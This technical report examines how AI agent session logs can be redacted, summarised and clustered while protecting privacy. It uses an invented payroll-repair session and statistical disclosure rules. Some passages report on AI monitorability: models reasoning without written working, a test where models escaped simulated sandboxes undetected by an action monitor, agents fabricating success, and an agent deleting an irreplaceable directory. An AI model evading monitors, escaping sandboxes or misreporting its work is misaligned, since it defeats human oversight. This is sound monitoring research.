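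Detection rates vary between recognisers and depend on the labels used to score them. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) compared several recognisers at settings that allowed false alarms on at most 0.25% of ordinary chat data. On one benchmark, the paper's own model found 98.6% of credit card numbers and a widely used alternative from NVIDIA found 70.7%. A third model found either 87.0% or 29.8% of driving licence numbers in the same examples, depending on which of two sets of labels counted as correct.

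Private information is harder to find in screenshots. For *GUIGuard-Bench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) labelled private information in 4,080 screenshots from 241 agent trajectories and tested eight models. On average, the models could tell whether an Android screenshot contained anything private 89.0% of the time, but they found only 52.9% of the private items. In desktop screenshots, they found 13.5%. The scoring is strict because a model must give both an item's text and its position, but a redaction tool needs the position to cover the item. For clustering, the safest choice is to discard images.

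A large language model can also use context to tell real secrets from harmless strings. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) trained a model to do this and reported an F1 score of 0.985, a measure that accounts for both missed secrets and false alarms. But a pattern scanner had already selected every candidate, so the model could correct the scanner's false alarms but couldn't find secrets the scanner had missed.

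Asking a model to rewrite the whole log avoids that limit, but it is expensive because the output is nearly as long as the input, and the results are still mediocre. *RedactionBench* (2026) scores how closely a tool's redactions match the correct ones. Across 200 documents, the best systems, leading models with access to tools, averaged 0.71 out of 1. Models may also protect some kinds of private data less well than others. In Guo and colleagues' office tasks, which did not test redaction, agents leaked credit card details 17.1% of the time and personal preferences 84.7% of the time. A model rewriting logs could easily show the same pattern.

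The remaining method keeps approved fields and drops everything else. Zhu and colleagues removed messages and tool contents from their logs, then later used a fixed list to restore some names of the programs that agents ran. They kept 351 of the 1,044 distinct names, which covered 99.04% of all uses, and replaced the rest with labels such as `custom_1`. Leaving a safe name off the list does not expose private data. For example, the name of one well-known public product stays hidden until somebody approves it.

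For the payroll session, an allowed list would remove the password and all 212 employees, regardless of how the log formatted them. It would keep `grep`, `cat` and `psql`, and probably replace the deployment script with another numbered label. The remaining commands can show some of what the agent did, but an analyst would see a database query without learning that it returned people's salaries. An allowed list is the most reliable protection if none of the approved fields contains free text, but it also discards the most information.

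### Why small miss rates matter in long sessions

A detector that catches 99% of secrets sounds safe. But if a session contains $m$ secrets and the detector catches each with probability $r$, the chance that it misses at least one is

$$P(\text{at least one miss}) = 1 - r^m$$

With $r = 0.99$ and $m = 20$, that is 18%.

| Chance of catching each secret | 5 secrets | 20 secrets | 100 secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
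| 80% | 67% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 41% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

To keep the risk of missing any of 20 secrets below 1%, the detector would have to catch each one about 99.95% of the time. None of the recognisers or scanners above comes with evidence that it reaches this rate on agent logs.

The formula assumes that misses are independent, which is often false. A pattern scanner that misses a key once will miss it again in the same surroundings. For the Anthropic key that appeared 109 times in one session, the formula gives a 67% chance of at least one miss at $r = 0.99$. If every appearance looks the same to the scanner, the true chance is 1%. However the misses are related, the probability is between $1-r$ and $m(1-r)$, which is 1% to 20% for 20 secrets at $r = 0.99$.

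Dependence between misses changes how many sessions contain a missed secret, but not the average number of secrets missed. In 100,000 sessions with 20 secrets each, a detector that catches 99% of secrets will miss about 20,000. These will be spread over about 18,000 sessions if misses are independent, but only about 1,000 if the detector misses either all of a session's secrets or none. The second case affects fewer sessions but may not be safer, because those sessions would probably share a cause, such as one company's unusual key format, and a cluster made up of them could expose that company repeatedly.

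A missed secret is published only if the summarising model copies it and the later checks also miss it.

### CanaryBench

*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tests that last part of the process by planting strings in conversations and looking for them in published cluster descriptions. The benchmark generates 3,000 artificial single-message conversations on 24 topics. Each conversation has a 60% chance of receiving "canaries", which are invented email addresses, phone numbers, street addresses or unusual phrases. The benchmark then uses k-means to group the conversations by the words they contain, and describes each group by quoting examples from it.

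Only 51 of the 1,835 planted strings, or canaries, were published (2.8%), but they were spread so evenly that at least one appeared from 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any (96.2%). Mehta regards this as the expected result of quoting people. A second method described each cluster with keywords, as an example of how to avoid copying, but the paper's main results don't include figures for it.

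Mehta then added two protections at once, withholding clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and removing strings that matched patterns for emails, phone numbers, postcodes and canaries. No canary appeared in any published description. The number of published clusters fell 41%, from 54 to 32, while a measure of how similar the conversations in each cluster were barely changed (0.653 before, 0.662 after).

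The paper doesn't test the protections separately, but its counts show that redaction prevented most of the leaks. The size rule removed 22 clusters. Even if all 22 had been leaking, at least 28 of the remaining 32 would have leaked without redaction, assuming they quoted the same examples. The redaction patterns covered canary-like strings, however, so the tool was partly searching for what the experimenter had planted. The result of zero leaks therefore shows that a filter can remove strings whose form it already has, but it doesn't give a recall rate for unfamiliar secrets.

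The test is even weaker evidence about agent sessions, because it used single messages, each with one topic and a few identifiers in plain view. Sessions also contain tool results and files, and a key may appear first in a configuration file and later, encoded, in a command. The test also counts only exact matches. A description that mentioned "a haulage firm whose payroll export drops leading zeros from sort codes" might point to Tarnbrook but would score as perfectly private, as would one that included all but the last character of a password. Mehta acknowledges that patterns miss paraphrased and descriptive identifiers.

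The 96.2% figure doesn't apply to Anthropic Insights either, because that pipeline doesn't quote conversations. CanaryBench also doesn't include anyone trying to extract data, unlike the Cliopatra study, which measures leakage under attack.

### Redacting before or after summarising

A pipeline can clean the session before a model summarises it, clean the summary afterwards, or do both. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026), a study of how agent logs can help code reviewers, recommends scanning both sensitive sessions, before any analysis, and anything derived from them.

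Cleaning first means finding the password and 212 sets of personal details in the raw payroll log. A recogniser that caught 99% of the names would miss about two, and one that caught 90% would miss about 21. It could also remove too much. If it replaced every sort code with the same label, the data would no longer show the summarising model that some codes began with zero, which was the fault. Consistent stand-ins that preserve the relevant feature, such as "EMPLOYEE_1, sort code beginning with 0", would avoid this, but somebody has to design them for each kind of data.

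Cleaning after summarising is much easier, because the summary of the payroll session would probably contain nothing to remove. If the model had added that the fault affected Miriam Osei, a recogniser could search a complete sentence for the name, and one sentence is short enough to check with a large model. But by then the summarising model has already received the whole transcript. That matters most when another company runs the model, which is one reason Entire's tool redacts transcripts before sending them to an outside model. It also matters if a tool result contains hidden instructions for the model to copy what it finds.

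A credential scanner won't catch details that identify a company but aren't secret, whether it runs on the log or the summary. For example, it would miss `ledgerbridge` in both.

Using both checks is better if they fail for different reasons. As an invented example, suppose that the first check removes 90% of names before the summarising model receives them, that the model copies one in a thousand of the names it receives, and that the second check catches 99% of those that reach the summary. With neither check, 100,000 sessions like Tarnbrook's would put about 21,200 names into summaries. The first check alone would reduce that to 2,120, the second alone to 212, and both together to about 21. The last figure assumes that the checks are independent. Running the same pattern scanner twice would achieve very little, because a scanner that misses `plum-harbour-41` in the configuration file will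 also miss it in the summary.

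## Reducing a long session to a short description

Even a perfectly redacted session is too long to cluster, because clustering needs a sentence or two per record. The payroll repair, for example, took 140 steps. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that most of a long log is irrelevant to any given failure. Models can now read such a log in a single pass, so the hard part is choosing what to include in the description.

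Much of a long session is repetition. The programs that agents run most often in the SyFI TraceLab sessions search files, extract parts of them or print progress messages. `echo`, which only prints text, accounts for 18.1% of all program runs. A summary can drop most of these steps without loss, but a single command can matter more than everything around it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim et al., 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find. This destroyed weeks of computation because the directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, but the benchmark still scored the run as solved.

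The order of the steps also matters. An agent that runs the tests before deploying takes the same steps as one that runs them afterwards, but only the first has been careful. In the payroll session, the developer agreed to the database query before the agent ran it. If the developer had agreed afterwards, the agent would have read 212 people's pay without permission. The session also has several goals, so a one-sentence description has to favour one of them.

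### Cutting text out

The simplest method is truncation, in which the pipeline deletes part of the log and has a model summarise the rest. The pipeline might keep the beginning, which usually contains the request, and the end, which contains the agent's closing reply. The first 20 and last 10 steps of the payroll session would include the configuration file and the deployment, but not the query or the code change. If a decisive step is equally likely to fall anywhere, keeping 30 of 140 steps preserves it 21% of the time.

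A pipeline could instead keep every step and shorten each tool result to, say, its first 1,000 characters. This preserves the order of the actions and removes most of the bulk, but it does little for privacy. The payroll query returned rows of about 30 characters, so the shortened result would still include the names and pay of about 33 employees.

Leaving out the results altogether avoids this, but it often removes the only evidence that an action worked. Without the result, `./deploy.sh payrun production` looks the same whether the release succeeded or crashed. *The Complexity Trap* (2025) found that hiding old tool outputs worked as well as having a model summarise them when the aim was to keep a coding agent's context small. However, an agent can reopen a file if it needs the contents, which an analyst can't do.

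More selective methods require information about what to look for. *TrajAudit* (2026) diagnoses failed coding runs by giving a model the test code and the error description, which point it to the part of the log most likely to contain the cause. A clustering pipeline has no comparable information for most sessions.

### Summarising blocks and merging the summaries

Another approach divides the log into blocks, has a model summarise each one, and has a model combine the summaries. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues described a version of this in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (February 2025). Anthropic's safety staff built it to watch for misuse of a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. Each block is one prompt and its reply, which together can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images. A model reduces each block to a few hundred tokens covering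 the user's intent and any real-world outcomes. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, and reports on the overall pattern. This can reveal misuse such as a click farm, where each click looks harmless on its own.

Staff compared the interaction summaries with the originals and rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to judge harm. The standard was fairly lenient, since a summary with minor deficiencies passed. The ratings cover only the interaction summaries. The combined reports were harder to check because they contain more abstract inferences, so the model had to cite representative interactions that reviewers could open.

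Supporting quotations are hard to reconcile with privacy. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prompts a model to find patterns in a batch of trajectory summaries and support them with short quotations. These help a researcher trace a claim, but a quotation from a customer's session could contain a name or a password. Sumers and colleagues apply the same access rules to their summaries as to the original text, which suits a tool for investigating misuse but wouldn't allow the summaries to be published.

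The main weakness of this method is that each stage can lose something. Suppose that a block summary keeps a decisive step with probability 0.8, and that a merge keeps it with probability 0.7 if it is still there. The step then reaches the final description with probability

$$0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.56$$

or 56% of the time. Longer sessions need more rounds of merging. With $L$ rounds, the probability is $0.8 \times 0.7^L$. A session of 1,438 steps, split into blocks of 20, gives 72 block summaries. Merging ten at a time takes two rounds, and survival falls to 39%.

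The chance that a short description preserves a finding falls faster when the finding depends on a combination of steps, such as reading salary records and later sending them to an outside address. If the description has an independent 56% chance of including each step, it includes both only 31% of the time.

These losses also distort counts. If 1,000 of 100,000 sessions contain a decisive step, about 560 of the descriptions will include it, so the behaviour will appear to occur in 0.56% of sessions instead of 1%. An analyst who knew the survival rate could correct for it, but the rate probably varies with the behaviour. An agent that notices a wrongful deletion may spend twenty steps apologising and restoring files, and the summary will include some of that, whereas a deletion that nobody notices may take up only one line. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, agents never detected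 their first mistake 38.5% of the time, so the errors most likely to be missing from summaries are common.

Sometimes the harness has already summarised the session before the pipeline receives it. Agents that run out of context write a handoff summary and continue from it, and these summaries can be wrong about what the agent may do. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) reports invented restrictions in 1.2–2.4% of readable handoff summaries and invented authorisations in 0.1–1.3%. These rates are probably underestimates, because the model readers checked only summaries that rules had flagged. In the payroll session, a summary could turn permission for one query into permission to use the live database. A pipeline that received only the later requests could not detect the error.

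### Asking fixed questions of the whole session

A model can also read the whole session and answer a fixed list of questions, which avoids merging. Anthropic did this in its June 2026 study of Claude Code. One classifier assigned each session to one of nine kinds of work, such as building something new, fixing something broken or operating software. Another listed the meaningful decisions in the session, sorted them into planning and execution, and attributed each to Claude or the user. This produces a set of categories and numbers instead of a paragraph.

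Asking a model specific questions about a session makes minor events more likely to be recorded. A one-sentence summary of the payroll repair has little room for a database query, but a model asked whether the agent read personal records can answer yes without leaving anything else out. But somebody has to think of the question first, which gives up much of clustering's ability to find the unexpected. If the model can choose only one category from a list, it must also classify the payroll repair as either fixing something broken or operating software, though it was both.

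Fixed headings with free-text answers are a reasonable compromise, although the free text brings back some of the privacy risk. *GenMem* (2026), a paper on memory for agents, prompts a model to summarise a run as a numbered list of steps, the steps that most affected the answer, and the evidence visible in the run. If the log contains only a final answer, the model must mark the run as low-evidence rather than describe a procedure it did not observe.

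Models answer broad questions more consistently than specific ones. Rahman and colleagues asked two models to classify mistakes that human annotators had already marked. They measured the models' agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.66 when the models chose among ten families of mistake, but only 0.30 when they chose the exact type from a list of 88. Agreement doesn't prove that either model was right, but at 0.30 the specific labels would be an unreliable basis for clustering.

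Models also have trouble identifying the step that mattered. For the TRAVERSE benchmark, annotators marked the first mistake in long runs, and Rahman and colleagues asked six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, to find it. The best accuracy was 26.8% on software tasks and 32.3% on terminal tasks, and accuracy fell as the runs got longer. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher figure on different data. The best method identified the failing step in 45.2% of 126 failed runs, compared with 11.9% for random guessing.

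Scores like these depend heavily on the data. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026) describes 116 runs with errors in which 68.1% of first errors came at the first tool call, so a program that always guessed the first call would be right that often. Papers also differ in which error they look for. *AgentRx* (2026) looks for the first failure the agent can't recover from, which may come long after the first mistake. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) found no clear relationship between run length and accuracy on one dataset, but locating errors precisely became particularly difficult in the very long runs of another.

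Newer models may do better than the six in TRAVERSE, and training also seems to help. Rahman and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the human labels, and it located mistakes better than all six. A model that small would need little enough compute to run on every session.

Sumers and colleagues' 96% and the 27% on TRAVERSE are compatible because they measure different things. A description can be fair overall and still omit that the agent deleted a directory. It could also mention the deletion without recognising it as a mistake, so failing to locate an error doesn't necessarily mean leaving it out of the summary. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a full reading of 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A useful fixed question might therefore be whether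 any tool result contradicted what the agent believed.

### Keeping only the commands

A command skeleton discards all the prose and keeps the names of the programs that the agent ran, in order. SyFI TraceLab extracts them with an ordinary parser that follows the grammar of Bash, a common command language. It reduces

`git status && grep x file | head -10`

to

`git && grep | head`

The file name, the search term and the number of lines are gone, but the symbols still show that the second command ran only if the first succeeded and that `grep` passed its output to `head`. The parser replaces complicated constructions with labels such as `<loops>` or `<assign>`, so their contents don't leak.

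The parser named every program in 98.86% of 423,280 shell calls, without using a model. The rest include commands that choose a program only when they run, and text that the parser couldn't interpret. The method extracts program names reliably, takes little compute, gives repeatable results and doesn't invent details. But the figure doesn't measure how well it establishes what the programs did, which is much harder. In the payroll session, `psql` could stand for a query that reads the employee table or one that deletes it. Many calls run a Python script, and the skeleton doesn't show the script's contents.

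Clustering by skeleton might also group sessions by product instead of by task. Claude Code runs an average of 5.6 programs per shell call and relies on `grep` and `head`, while Codex runs 1.5 and often uses `sed` for similar work. A Claude Code session and a Codex session repairing the same payroll fault could therefore have quite different skeletons, while two Claude Code sessions on unrelated tasks could look alike. Replacing program names with broader activities, such as "search files" or "change a database", would reduce this problem. Shell calls make up only 56.9% of tool calls in the collection, so a skeleton would also need separate labels for edits, web searches and messages.

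### Combining many runs into a workflow graph

Process mining reconstructs a procedure from records of people or software carrying it out. The input is an event log of many cases, each an ordered sequence of events. The output is a graph whose nodes are activities and whose arrows show which activity followed which, and how often. Unlike a list of commands, the graph shows where cases diverge.

Agent logs first need some preparation because the same activity can appear in many forms. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that maps differently worded replies to one activity, such as requesting confirmation. *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) turns coding logs into graphs divided into phases so that researchers can compare successful and failed runs. *FlowScout* (2026) finds the most common process in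 a set of tool sequences and replaces the actual tools with generic positions. For clustering, this replacement would also remove private names such as `ledgerbridge`.

The steps that make a graph readable also remove rare events. The method in *Using Process Mining to Generate AI Agents from Software Engineering Process Records* (2026) keeps only activities above a threshold. If one run in a thousand deletes a backup, the deletion will probably fall below that threshold, and the most common process won't include it either.

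David, Mulian and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Feature Analysis*, combine a graph with clustering to find out why an agent behaves inconsistently and then correct its instructions. In their small example, an agent controls access to a protected resource and is told to "Reject users that are unauthorized and untrusted." It isn't clear whether a user must be both to be rejected. They asked the agent 100 times whether to admit Trudy, an invented user who is authorised but untrusted, and obtained 98 valid runs.

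Process mining turned these runs into a graph with three nodes, one for a coordinating agent and two for the agents that check whether a user is authorised and trusted. The pipeline then embedded the final answers and grouped them with k-means. One cluster of 58 answers expressed the rule "allow unless both unauthorized and untrusted", and another of 37 contained apologies and refusals. Each of the remaining three answers formed its own cluster, and the analysis treated them as negligible.

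To explain the split, a model rewrote each log entry as one plain sentence about the action and its object. The model then looked at 20 examples per cluster and proposed features that might separate the clusters. Each run became a row of ones and zeros recording which features were present. In a decision tree, which splits data by one feature at a time, the most informative features were how the agent refused and how it expressed the condition. A model used this analysis to write additional instructions, which raised accuracy on the example from 50% to 87%.

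For usage research, the table of ones and zeros is probably the most valuable part, because it describes a long run compactly without quoting it and lets an analyst count the features. The table can't represent quantities, so a query returning two employees looks the same as one returning 212. Comparing good and bad runs also can't reveal a fault that all of them share, so David and colleagues needed a separate check for that. They haven't tested whether a fresh sample of runs would produce the same features.

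A common pattern may also be a poor predictor of the outcome. In the larger tests, agents skipped a required check in 68% of failing runs, but also in 55% of successful ones.

Graphs work best when many runs follow the same instructions, because the pipeline can then match one run's steps with another's. The payroll repair happened once, so comparing it with repairs at other companies would require activities broad enough to cover them all, such as "inspect code", "query data", "edit" and "release".

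### The payroll session under three methods

The outputs below are invented but follow the methods described above. The skeleton covers the five tool calls shown earlier from the session.

| Method | What it would keep | What it would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Block summaries and a merge | "The agent found why sort codes lost their leading zeros, corrected the export and released it." | The database query and the developer's permission for it |
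| Fixed questions | Kind of work: fixing something broken. Read personal data: yes. Asked first: yes. Changed a live system: yes. | The cause of the fault, and anything nobody asked about |
| Command skeleton | `grep`, `cat`, `psql`, edit, `custom_1` | The purpose, the permission, the employees and whether the release worked |

With blocks of 20 steps, the summary of steps 41 to 60 would probably mention a query for staff records. The merge would then drop the query, because the agent ran it only to confirm the fault. A block boundary could also separate the developer's approval from the query, and the model would then describe the query as unapproved.

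Yes-or-no answers and approved command names can't contain the password, but a block summary could if the model didn't follow its instructions. Fixed questions describe this session best, but only because their author already suspected that agents read personal data and change live systems.

### The request, the reply and the actions

Each method can describe what the user wanted, what the agent reported or what it did. The request is the easiest to use because it is short, many companies ask for similar things, and the original chat pipeline already extracts the user's task. Anthropic's nine kinds of work also describe a session's goal. But a description of the request can't distinguish an agent that repairs the payroll export from one that was given the same request and accidentally deletes the payroll table.

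The closing reply is equally short and much less reliable. Rahman and colleagues found a recurring group of agents that fabricated success. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that, in one public set of failed runs, 45% of the hand-crafted cases ended when a provider's content filter caused a crash and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. A pipeline that summarised the reply would wrongly attribute it to the agent.

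Actions are the best evidence of behaviour, but they take up the most text and contain the most private data. Anthropic uses some of this evidence to measure success. It counts a session as a verified success only if a model judges that the person achieved the goal and the transcript also contains concrete evidence of this, such as passing tests, a matching commit or explicit confirmation from the user. An independent comparison with telemetry can catch some of the remaining errors.

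Actions don't always show why an agent took them. An agent might delete a directory because it was the largest one, because the user asked, or because it contained evidence of an earlier mistake. The agent's written reasoning can distinguish these cases, if the provider has access to it. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, monitors that saw only actions and final outputs did far worse than monitors that read the reasoning.

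That source of evidence is getting weaker. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are declining. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are declining faster than the institute anticipated. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. According to the Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without any written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for previously tested models was about six minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a separate test on a wider range of tasks, estimates that the figure is probably 15 to 40 minutes and cites the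 institute's estimate of 30 minutes.

A pipeline can't summarise reasoning that an agent never wrote down. If an agent works out silently which records to delete, the log will contain the command and perhaps a brief comment. A summarising model will have to guess at the purpose, and may well produce a sensible explanation that is wrong. The mathematics tests show what models can do without writing, but they don't measure how often agents leave important decisions unexplained. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), from OpenAI researchers, links better pretraining to better unwritten reasoning and concludes that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

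Looking only at actions doesn't fully solve the problem. The institute also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and the figure excludes the 64% of test runs in which it refused. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The test provides little evidence about ordinary sessions, but it suggests that a monitor can miss harmful behaviour even with a complete list of actions.

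Storing the request, the reply and the actions as separate facets, rather than in one summary, makes sense because it preserves disagreements between them, which are often the main finding. For example, if the reply reports a successful release but the deployment command returned an error, a single summary will probably include only one version.

### What privacy and behaviour lose together

Each successive reduction of the raw log removes private details and distinctions between sessions. This happens quickly with step 58 of the payroll repair, the query for employees' pay.

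| Description | Private detail remaining | What would look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Full command and result | Names, sort codes and pay of 212 people | Only an identical query and result |
| Command without its result | Names of the table and its columns | A query that found nobody |
| `psql` | None | A command deleting every employee record |
| "Repaired a payroll export" | None | A session that never opened the database |

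Let $f(x)$ be the description of session $x$, and let $g$ be everything the pipeline does afterwards. If two sessions have the same description, then

$$f(x) = f(x') \quad\Rightarrow\quad g(f(x)) = g(f(x'))$$

Better clustering can't recover a distinction that the description has removed. This loss of detail protects Tarnbrook's privacy when its session looks like thousands of other repairs, but it would also hide an agent that quietly deleted the table.

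A short description can sometimes protect privacy without losing much useful detail, because the details that identify a customer often aren't the ones that characterise the agent's behaviour. "Read personal records from a live database, with permission" leaves out the company, the employees and the software, but still distinguishes the session from one with an unauthorised query or a deletion. A pipeline can record these facts as yes-or-no answers: whether the agent changed a live system, read personal data, asked permission first and got the result it reported.

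Adding more answers eventually brings the privacy problem back. Ten yes-or-no questions allow $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations, or an average of about 98 sessions per combination in a sample of 100,000. Twenty questions allow more than a million combinations, so most would be empty and many of the rest would contain a single session. Real answers are unevenly distributed, so some sessions would have a unique combination even with ten questions. A session in which an agent deleted live data without asking and then reported success might well be one of them.

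## Grouping sessions and setting minimum group sizes

Once each session has a short description, the pipeline groups related sessions and determines which groups are large enough to release. Both steps are harder for agents than for chat, because an agent session has several reasonable descriptions and one company may run thousands of sessions.

### How the question decides the groups

The clustering step embeds the answers to one question, so two sessions land close together only if their answers to that question are similar. Tamkin and colleagues point out that a question about the topic of a conversation and one about the user's prompting style would give the same conversation different neighbours. Four invented agent sessions show how far this can go:

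| Session | Task | Main tool | Cause of failure | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarnbrook's payroll export | Repair an export | Database | None | Asked first |
| A shop's order export | Repair an export | Spreadsheet | Out-of-date copy | Didn't ask |
| A clinic's patient records | Remove duplicates | Database | Out-of-date copy | Didn't ask |
| A club's membership list | Remove duplicates | Spreadsheet | None | Didn't ask |

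Each column divides the sessions differently. Grouping by task produces two clusters with one failure in each. Only grouping by cause of failure puts the two out-of-date copies in a cluster of their own, which may be the pattern a developer could act on. The "None" option keeps the payroll repair out of the failure clusters. Anthropic warns researchers that a model required to name a problem in every record will name one, however minor.

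For its February 2026 study, Anthropic clustered API tool calls by what the agent was doing, and Claude Code's pauses by the reason for them. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Anthropic also had Claude score how independently the agent was acting in each tool call, from 1 to 10, and then averaged the scores within each cluster of actions. The cluster "Deploy bug fixes and patches to production web applications", where Tarnbrook's release would probably belong, averaged 4.8. That could mean that all these agents were moderately independent, or that half were closely supervised and half were hardly supervised. Grouping by independence would separate the two cases.

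The wording of a question also affects the clusters. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that some questions worked well on WildChat but produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. Anthropic removed one facet from the results it gave to researchers at Oxford because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had distorted the clusters.

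The grouping also depends partly on chance. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and small differences in how the model words its summaries can split one topic among several clusters. If the minimum is 50 sessions, the pipeline won't release a topic with 80 if k-means divides it into two clusters of 40. Anthropic recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is, and open-ended clusters for finding out what each category contains.

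### Sessions with several goals

K-means assigns each session to one cluster, so the payroll repair can count as a repair or as a software release, but not both. This can cause large undercounts. If agents release software in 10,000 sessions, but in 7,000 of them the release follows a longer repair that dominates the description, the release cluster will contain about 3,000 sessions. The omissions may also not be random, since Tamkin and colleagues found that when summaries of long conversations left out some of the requests, the model typically kept the more harmful ones.

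A separate facet can at least show how many sessions involve more than one task. The *Data Documentation* for Anthropic's published statistics on how people use Claude for work lists a facet that records whether a conversation involves a single task or several.

Soft assignment lets a session belong partly to several clusters. One common version gives session $i$ a weight in cluster $j$ that falls with the distance between its embedding $x_i$ and the cluster's centre $\mu_j$:

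$$w_{ij} = \frac{e^{-\lVert x_i-\mu_j\rVert^2/T}}{\sum_l e^{-\lVert x_i-\mu_l\rVert^2/T}}$$

The weights for each session add up to 1, and a larger $T$ spreads them more evenly. The payroll session might receive 0.6 for repairs, 0.3 for releases and 0.1 for database work. These weights measure how similar a sentence is to each cluster, not how the agent spent its time. Soft weights also complicate minimum sizes, because a thousand sessions with a weight of 0.05 each add up to 50 even if none of them is really about the cluster's subject.

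The alternative is to split the session into segments before summarising it. The payroll log would be divided into a repair, a database query and a release, each summarised and clustered separately. The boundaries are debatable, since the agent ran the query to confirm the fault and it could count as part of the repair. Splitting also hides connections between steps, as sampling single tool calls does.

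When sessions are split into segments, counting records no longer reliably protects privacy, because one session with 40 similar segments could fill a cluster by itself. The pipeline therefore has to label each segment with its session and account numbers, and count distinct sessions and accounts. With that precaution, segmentation is probably better for agents than soft assignment, because it uses the log instead of a one-sentence summary that may have left out the session's second goal.

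### Why the count must be of the right thing

The best-known formal version of a minimum group size is k-anonymity, which the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney described in a 2002 paper. Here $k$ is the minimum group size, not the number of clusters. A table with quasi-identifiers such as age and postcode is k-anonymous if every combination of their values in the table appears in at least $k$ records. Somebody who knows a person's age and postcode can then narrow the search to no fewer than $k$ records.

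This guarantee is hard to apply to free text, because free text has no fixed columns and almost any phrase might help identify someone. Anthropic's pipeline keeps only the simpler part of the idea, requiring a minimum number of conversations and accounts in each group.

A cluster can meet both of those minimums and still expose a company's plans. Suppose a pipeline requires at least 100 sessions and 25 accounts per cluster, and produces one called "Move insurance claims from a retired mainframe to a new supplier". If all the accounts belong to employees of one insurer that has not announced the change, the cluster's name could reveal it.

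| What the pipeline counts | In the cluster | Minimum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 120 | 100 | Pass |
| Accounts | 45 | 25 | Pass |
| Organisations | 1 | 5 | Fail |

The cluster hides each employee among 45, but the sensitive fact is about the insurer. All 45 accounts come from that company, so adding another thousand of its accounts wouldn't protect the insurer.

Statistical offices have dealt with this problem for decades. The British Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026) warns that when everyone in a table cell belongs to the same school or prison, the institution needs protection as well as the people. For business surveys, the guidance applies the minimum count to enterprise groups (all the legal units under common ownership). Applying it at that level also protects each group's subsidiaries and sites, whereas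 applying it to subsidiaries or sites doesn't protect the group.

How many organisations a cluster needs depends on what they already know about one another. A cluster with two companies is unsafe because each can recognise its own work and attribute the rest to the other. sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a handbook chapter for European statistical offices, gives three as the usual minimum. British law forbids publishing the number of returns to a business survey if it is below five.

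For API data, Anthropic already uses something close to a minimum number of organisations per cluster. In the February 2026 study, it withheld clusters with too few distinct tool calls or too few customers. For consumer data, it sets minimum numbers of conversations and users instead. A minimum number of users does not directly prevent someone from linking a recognisable company to a non-public activity, which is a harm in Anthropic's privacy threat model.

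### Dominance rules

A cluster can meet the minimum number of organisations and still be mostly about one of them. The sdcTools chapter gives the example of a region with 51 mining companies, one of which accounts for 99% of the turnover. The regional total is then a close estimate of that company's turnover, and everyone in the industry knows which company it is.

Statistical offices use two main tests for this. Let $x_1 \ge x_2 \ge \dots$ be the organisations' contributions, in descending order, and let $X$ be their total. Under the $(n,k)$ dominance rule, where $k$ is now a percentage, a group is unsafe if its $n$ largest contributors together exceed $k\%$ of the total:

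$$x_1 + \dots + x_n > \frac{k}{100}X$$

Under the $p\%$ rule, it is unsafe if everyone except the two largest contributors adds up to less than $p\%$ of the largest:

$$X - x_1 - x_2 < \frac{p}{100}x_1$$

The second rule protects the largest contributor from the second largest, which can subtract its own figure from the total. The Government Analysis Function gives (1,75) and (2,90) as example settings for the dominance rule and says $p$ is typically between 5 and 25.

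Suppose a cluster has 400 sessions from six organisations, which contributed 340, 36, 10, 6, 5 and 3. It meets a minimum of five organisations, but it fails the (1,75) rule because the largest organisation supplied 85% of the sessions. It also fails the $p\%$ rule with $p = 10$, because the four smallest organisations together supplied 24 sessions, which is less than 10% of 340 (34). The second-largest organisation could subtract its 36 sessions from 400 and estimate the largest organisation's total as 364, which is only 7% too high.

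The pipeline has to add up the sessions from all of a company's accounts before applying either rule. If the leading company's 340 sessions came from 40 accounts, the average account would hold about 2% of the cluster and nothing would look wrong. Statistical software has an option to combine a company's branches into a single contributor.

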